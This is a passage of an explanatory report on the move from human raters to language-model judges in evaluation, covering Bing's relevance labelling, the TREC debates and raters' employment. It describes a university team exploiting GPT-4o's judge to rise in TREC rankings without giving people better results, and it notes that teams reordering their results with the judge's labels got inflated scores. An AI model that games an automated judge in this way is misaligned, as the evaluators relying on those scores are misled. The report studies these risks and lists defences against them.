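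$$\Phi\left(\frac{(p - 0.5)\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 2 into about 98%.

| Right on one sentence | Right about the systems, 100 sentences | Right about the systems, 2,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 58% | 81% |
| 52% | 66% | 96% |
| 55% | 84% | over 99.9% |

With 2,000 sentences, a judge whose accuracy on single sentences improves from 50% to 52% goes from chance to 96% accuracy at ranking the systems. Further improvement on single sentences then barely changes the ranking accuracy. Real judges don't reach 96% so easily because some of their errors are consistent, and the human ranking contains errors too.

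The jump in Kocmi and Federmann's results also appears in the scores for single translations, so averaging cannot fully explain it. Where they could calculate tau for Babbage and Curie, it was between −0.12 and 0.07, compared with 0.28 for text-davinci-002 with the main prompt. The improvement was real, but it is less clear that it was sudden, because they tested no model between Curie and text-davinci-002. From text-davinci-002 to GPT-4, tau rose by about a third, to 0.37, while accuracy on pairs of systems rose only from 85.8% to 89.8%, so someone who looked only at the rankings would have underestimated how much judges were still improving.

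JudgeBench's scoring rule can exaggerate differences between judges in another way. If a judge is right on each call with probability $q$, and its errors in the two orders are independent, it is right in both orders with probability $q^2$. An improvement from 75% to 90% per call then becomes one from 56% to 81%, close to the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real per-call difference between these two models could be larger than 15 points, but it may well be smaller than the reported gap.

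By 2026, some rankings barely depended on which leading model did the grading. *Magis-Bench* (2026) had four leading models grade 23 models' answers to 74 questions from Brazilian judicial exams, using the official rubrics. The four resulting rankings were nearly identical, with a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 1 is perfect agreement. The graders included Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, so upgrading from one to the other barely changed the order. Legal experts might still have ranked the models differently, because the graders could share the same biases.

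*PLawBench* (2026), another legal benchmark, did check its judges against people. Three legal experts graded the answers to at least 10% of the questions in each area of law, and the researchers compared their scores with those of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max. Gemini 3 Pro came closest to the experts, so it graded the rest.

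## When evaluators switched and what human raters do now

By the end of 2022, Microsoft and Anthropic were both using language models for work they would otherwise have given to human raters. Most published uses of model judges for chatbots came after GPT-4's release in March 2023.

### Adoptions, model releases and price cuts

The table lists the main adoptions alongside OpenAI's releases and price cuts. It dates research papers by publication, so the work began somewhat earlier.

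| Date | OpenAI releases and prices | Adoption of model judges |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | text-davinci-002 | |
| September 2022 | Davinci's price falls by two-thirds | |
| Late 2022 | ChatGPT (November) | Bing uses model labels for most of its offline metrics |
| December 2022 | | Anthropic publishes Constitutional AI |
| February 2023 | | Kocmi and Federmann test models as judges of translation |
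| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a tenth of the price of earlier GPT-3.5 models; GPT-4, at 15 times GPT-3.5 Turbo's price for text read | GPT-4 grades the chatbot Vicuna; G-Eval |
| May 2023 | | AlpacaFarm |
| June 2023 | | MT-Bench |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, at a third of GPT-4's price for text read | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May) | TREC compares model labels with its own assessors' labels |
| 2026 | | Magis-Bench has four models grade all its exam answers |

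Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training chatbots, replaced human raters with a model in part of the training, but people still did the final evaluation. To train the chatbot to be harmless, Anthropic had a model choose the less harmful of two replies according to a written principle. It still used human comparisons to train for helpfulness, and crowd workers compared the finished chatbots.

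Vicuna's developers released it on 30 March 2023, 16 days after GPT-4 came out. For the final test, they had GPT-4 grade Vicuna's answers to 80 questions. They announced that Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, though they called the test unscientific. Members of the same team did not publish evidence that GPT-4 agreed with human raters until the MT-Bench study in June.

Evaluators don't seem to have waited for GPT-4 to become cheaper. Vicuna's developers, G-Eval, AlpacaFarm and MT-Bench all used it within three months of its launch, and its first large price cut came five months after MT-Bench. But ChatGPT had appeared only four months before Vicuna, and a sudden need to grade chatbots would have produced much the same dates. We therefore can't tell from the timeline alone whether evaluators switched because model judges had improved or because there was more to grade.

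### Bing's switch in late 2022

Bing is the most important early case because it had a large human rating operation to replace. Search companies test changes to their engines partly with offline metrics, which they calculate from stored relevance labels rather than from live users' behaviour. Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft write that Bing has used language models "for most of our offline metrics since late 2022", alongside expert human labellers.

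That was several months before GPT-4's public release, but Microsoft had early access to OpenAI's models. In March 2023 it confirmed that the Bing chatbot it had launched in February already ran on GPT-4. Thomas and colleagues do not say which model Bing's labelling system used at the start. Their published comparison measures GPT-4 against a baseline of typical crowd workers.

| Labeller | Accuracy | Cost | Labels in a given time | Wait for results |
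|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 times | 1/100 | Hours to days |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 times | 1/15 | Hours to days |
| Typical crowd workers | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Hours |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 | 10 times | Minutes to hours |

GPT-4 cost a twentieth as much as typical crowd workers and a hundredth as much as the best ones. The accuracy figures are relative, and Microsoft did not publish the baseline, so a gain of 28% could mean a rise from 50% to 64% or from 70% to 90%.

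Microsoft again measures accuracy against searchers' own preferences. Employees, contractors and members of the public marked results from their own searches as good, neutral or bad. Microsoft used these marks to build a test set of about 2.5 million pairs of results, in about ten languages and from about 50 countries. In each pair, the searcher had preferred one result to the other. A labeller is accurate if it scores the preferred result higher.

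Microsoft kept people checking the model's labels after the switch. Every week, trained assessors relabel a sample of items the model recently labelled, and a specialist team investigates if the rate or pattern of disagreement changes. Large changes were rare, and the team agreed with the model about as often as with the assessors. Microsoft also has the model relabel a fixed set of queries, whose labels should stay the same from day to day. As labelling improved, the company had to build harder test sets to tell good labellers apart.

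Bing's engineers could label many more results than before, which let them detect smaller improvements. They also retrained parts of the ranking system on the model's labels. With everything else unchanged, this improved relevance about as much as Bing normally did in six months.

This is strong evidence that a model could replace most routine relevance labelling, although it comes from the company that built the system. Thomas and colleagues also point out that web search is a fairly easy case, since the model was trained on web pages. Because GPT-4 was cheaper and more accurate than the crowd, Bing's figures can't show which advantage persuaded Microsoft to switch. They also don't show how many crowd workers lost work as a result.

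### The objection that models are not people

Academic researchers got similar results but drew a different conclusion. In early 2023, Faggioli, Dietz, Clarke and colleagues had text-davinci-003 relabel documents from TREC 2021. Ranking the search systems by its labels gave a similar order to ranking them by the human labels, with a Kendall's tau of 0.86. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), their paper, presented the arguments on both sides and warned against abandoning human assessors.

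Their main objection was that "LLMs are not people". A search engine exists to serve people, so its evaluation should ultimately depend on what people find useful. They also worried about circularity, in which a model grades a search engine that contains the same kind of model. They considered two possible answers, that the labelling model might be too expensive to use inside a search engine, or that it might have information the search engine lacks. Falling prices weaken the first answer, because a search company can then run the labelling model on live searches.

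Ian Soboroff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs TREC, argued in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) that a labelling model limits the performance an evaluation can measure. No search engine can score higher than one that agrees with every label, so an engine that is better than the labelling model will lose points wherever the two disagree.

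Suppose ten documents are relevant to a query, and the labelling model labels eight of them as relevant, along with two irrelevant ones. Measured against these labels, a search engine that returns the ten relevant documents gets a precision of 80%, while an engine that makes the same mistakes as the model gets 100%.

Soboroff accepts that human labels have the same limit, since an engine that finds relevant documents the assessor missed will also lose points. He considers this more acceptable with human labels because search engines are supposed to match human understanding. In practice, the labeller needs to be clearly better than the systems it grades. A skilled person may stay ahead for some time, but a new search engine may soon contain a better model than the one that wrote the labels used to grade it.

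Soboroff allows some exceptions. A labelling model can be useful if it learns from labels people have already given to documents for the test queries, because those labels give it information the search engines lack. Models could also check human labels for mistakes or produce rough labels for training. Bing's method partly fits the first exception, because searchers' preferences guide the choice of prompt. But the model then labels many queries for which no searcher has given an opinion, and the ceiling still applies to those queries.

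### The TREC 2024 experiment

TREC soon tested the idea on new searches. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and Thakur, 2024) had reproduced Bing's method as open-source software. TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and writes an answer from them, used UMBRELA with GPT-4o alongside NIST's assessors. The organisers collected the queries shortly before the deadline, so GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen human labels for them.

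Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared four ways of labelling the passages that 77 search runs from 19 teams had found:

1. People labelled everything, for 27 queries.
2. UMBRELA removed the passages it considered irrelevant, and people labelled the rest without seeing its labels, for 29 queries.
3. UMBRELA removed the irrelevant passages, and people corrected its labels on the rest, for 30 queries.
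4. UMBRELA labelled everything, for all 301 queries.

UMBRELA's labels produced nearly the same ranking of runs as fully human labels, with a tau of 0.89 in the main comparison. The researchers concluded that model labels could replace human ones for ranking runs. Adding people to the model's process did not bring the rankings closer to the fully human ones. However, each of the first three methods used different queries, and about 30 queries may be too few to detect a modest benefit.

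Using a model could save a lot of labelling time. According to Soboroff, six contractors spend two to four weeks labelling for a typical TREC track, or roughly 480 to 960 hours combined if they work full time. Letting the model discard irrelevant passages reduced the number people had to read by about 40%.

UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors. Of about 330 passages per query, the assessors marked 172 as unrelated, and UMBRELA marked 108. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examines the same tendency in four small open models and warns that it can hide real differences between search systems.

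### Disagreement over the best systems

In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) objected that the tau of 0.89 was high in large part because the comparison included weak systems that any judge could recognise. Researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones. When Clarke and Dietz looked only at the top systems, the human and model rankings agreed much less.

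They then simulated every team using UMBRELA's labels to reorder its results before submitting them. The table gives the tau between human and model rankings before and after the reordering, where they reported it.

| Systems compared | Original results | Results reordered with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | | 0.38 |
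| Top 5 | | −0.40 |

A tau of 0.51 means people and the model disagreed about which system was better in about a quarter of pairs. The low figures for the best systems are a serious problem for anyone using UMBRELA to claim a small improvement. But the assessors had labelled only 27 queries, and the best systems were probably close in quality. Another group of assessors might also have reversed the order of many pairs, and Clarke and Dietz do not estimate how many. The figure of −0.40 is even weaker evidence, because five systems form only ten pairs.

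The simulation reduced agreement most in the middle of the ranking. Among the top 20 systems, reordering lowered tau only from 0.51 to 0.44, so most of the disagreement there existed before the reordering. But reordering greatly inflated scores on NDCG, a search metric that runs from 0 to 1 and rewards ranking relevant passages near the top. Twelve reordered systems had nearly perfect scores, above 0.95, by UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human labels.

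Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo had also tried to exploit the model judge in the real competition. The team gathered the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and had a model compare the best ones in pairs. Its run came 5th by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by human labels. This shows that a team can gain many places in the model judge's ranking without giving people better results, even if it does not know the judge's exact prompt.

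Another of the team's runs used a model judge in an ordinary way, to reorder the results of the organisers' baseline search. The reordering moved the search from 9th to 4th place by human labels and from 7th to 3rd by UMBRELA's. Model judges improve search engines, so teams will build them in, and circularity will become more common even if nobody tries to cheat.

Thomas and colleagues had acknowledged this risk at Bing. They thought it was not yet a problem, because the model still matched searchers' preferences better than human labellers did, but said this could change as language models played a larger part in ranking. Bing can check for it by collecting new preferences from searchers, which an academic group that relies on model labels alone does not have.

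Some researchers worked on both sides. Soboroff co-authored the TREC 2024 study, which appeared two months after his objections. Nick Craswell of Microsoft worked on the Bing paper and the TREC study, then wrote a list of precautions with Clarke and Dietz. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to keep the judge's identity and prompt secret, rotate judges, reserve one family of models for evaluation only, and keep collecting human labels for new queries.

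People who check a model's labels may accept wrong ones. Experiments have found that people who see a model's answer before giving their own tend to go along with it, even when it is plainly wrong. An evaluator can test for this by inserting some deliberately wrong labels and seeing whether the reviewers catch them, which is a useful precaution for any company that describes its process as human review.

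The same paper gives two examples of this arrangement. The design company Canva uses a model to invent documents and search queries for them, so its developers can test private search without reading customers' files. It rejects bad changes at this stage and tests the rest on real users. Valence, which makes an AI coach for employees, found that a model scored its own work more generously than people did, so it uses different models to write and score the coaching. It also adjusts the scores using human labels.

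### The division of labour in 2026

TREC kept using human assessors. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which people and models both work on nearly every step.

| Step | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Divide each request into topics | GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 draft a list | Review and edit the list |
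| Label passages for relevance | Five models label them | Label passages for 22 of the 105 requests |
| List the facts a good answer needs | Four models draft the facts and GPT-4.1 merges them | Rewrite, split and reweight the facts |
| Check which facts an answer contains | GPT-4.1 | Check some answers by hand |
| Check that sources support an answer | GPT-OSS 120B | Check the first source cited in each sentence |

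NIST's assessors had time to judge only each group's three highest-priority retrieval runs. The models' labels again ranked whole runs much as the human labels did, but they were less reliable for single requests. The organisers also invited teams to submit their own automatic relevance labels. The best submissions scored only 0.30 to 0.34 for agreement with the assessors, where 1 would be perfect. An evaluator could therefore trust such labels to rank very different systems, but not to decide whether a particular passage was relevant.

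In other TREC tracks, people decided what a good answer should contain. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes how assessors read documents in several languages and marked the important passages. During trial runs, a program turned these passages into criteria for grading reports. In the main evaluation, the assessors translated the important facts into English so that an assessor could write the criteria as questions and answers.

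*Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026) describes an evaluation track for systems that help readers judge whether news is trustworthy. People graded the original entries against weighted rubrics, and a model judge now applies the same rubrics to later systems, which have no human grades. The judge's ranking of the original entries correlated with the human ranking at a Kendall's tau of 0.872 for written reports and 0.678 for lists of questions a reader should ask. Ignoring ties, it disagreed with people about which of two systems was better in about 6% of pairs for reports and 16% for questions. The judge is probably good enough to rank a new report-writing system, but it is less reliable for small differences between question-writing systems.

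OpenAI divided the work similarly for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that it released in May 2025. A group of 262 physicians wrote the grading criteria, and GPT-4.1 checks the answers against them.

In these projects, a few people make decisions that a model then applies many times. An expert who writes a bad criterion can do more harm than a rater who misjudges one answer, because the model will repeat the expert's mistake on every answer it grades.

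Safety testing before a release partly follows the same pattern. In Anthropic's Petri assessments of new Claude models, for example, people contribute test ideas and model judges score the results.

### The number of human raters

If models were replacing human raters, the number of raters or the amount of work they did should have fallen. Few companies publish either figure, and the available reports show no consistent trend.

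The clearest job cuts were among Google's contractors. More than 200 people who evaluated and improved Google's AI products lost their jobs in August 2025, Wired reported the following month. Many had worked through the outsourcing company GlobalLogic. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train a system that could rate replies automatically. But the cuts came during a dispute over pay and working conditions, so they do not establish that a model took over the work.

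OpenAI seems to use more contractors now than in 2022, when it hired about 40 for InstructGPT. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a report for the news site 404 Media, cites an internal document saying that OpenAI-related projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. The projects differ too much for an exact comparison, but OpenAI kept paying people to rate answers after model judges became common. In one project, called Lily, hundreds of people read real conversations with ChatGPT and rate its replies, checking for example whether they flatter the user too much.

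Mercor, which hires some of these contractors, also grew quickly, with its valuation rising from \$2 billion in February 2025 to \$10 billion that October. These valuations are only indirect evidence of how much work people are doing, but they suggest investors expected demand for human judgement to continue.

Some of the work pays well above what crowd workers earned in earlier studies. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions reports of more than \$50 an hour on some assignments, compared with the median of \$21 that Dubois and colleagues paid in 2023. This could reflect a move towards more skilled work, as Mercor says it hires people for their expertise and judgement. But the higher rate may apply only to a few specialists, so it does not show what most raters earn.

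### Training work and evaluation work

Much of this employment may have little to do with evaluation. A company can use a judgment that one reply is better than another to train its next model or to measure its current one. Cox describes the contractors' work mainly as training, but also says that they rate and critique ChatGPT's replies. Cox does not say how many of these ratings, if any, OpenAI uses for evaluation. Wired describes the Google workers as both evaluating and improving products, so it is also unclear how much of their work was evaluation.

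Evaluation and training can overlap even when a source describes the work precisely. Bing used its model's labels both to measure search quality and to train its ranking system. The growth in contractors is therefore good evidence that AI companies still buy a lot of human feedback. But model judges could have taken over nearly all routine evaluation while training work grew, so the growth is weak evidence that people still do most evaluation.

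The total amount of evaluation has probably increased too. Engineers at Bing labelled many more search results once labels became cheap, and tools such as Petri produce thousands of conversations that no company would have paid people to read. Models can therefore do most of the grading without reducing human work by the same amount. "Displacing" seems accurate for routine labelling at Bing, but the employment record doesn't support it for human raters as a whole.

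### Raters who use AI

Some raters now use language models to do their work. Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about OpenAI's projects said that people had lost their jobs for this, and one called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Mercor says its contracts forbid using language models and that it removes contractors when it confirms they have used one.

Part of the human work is now checking that other contractors did their work without AI, which is difficult. Reviewers may not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, so they look for repeated words, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work. They are also not supposed to tell a contractor what made them suspicious, since that would make future cheating harder to detect. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even to correct their grammar or translate a text.

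These accounts come from a few anonymous contractors, so they can't show how common the practice is. One said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, which could still be a small share. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

Undetected AI use could make model judges look better than they are. Suppose a judge agrees with genuine human verdicts 70% of the time, but 20% of the supposedly human labels come from a model that agrees with the judge 95% of the time. The measured agreement would be

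$$0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.75$$

The judge would appear to match people five points better than it really did. Random answers would instead make a good judge look worse. Bad labels are especially harmful when an evaluator uses a small human sample to correct a judge, because the correction depends on the human labels being right on average. If only 200 labels are needed, it may be worth supervising the people who produce them.
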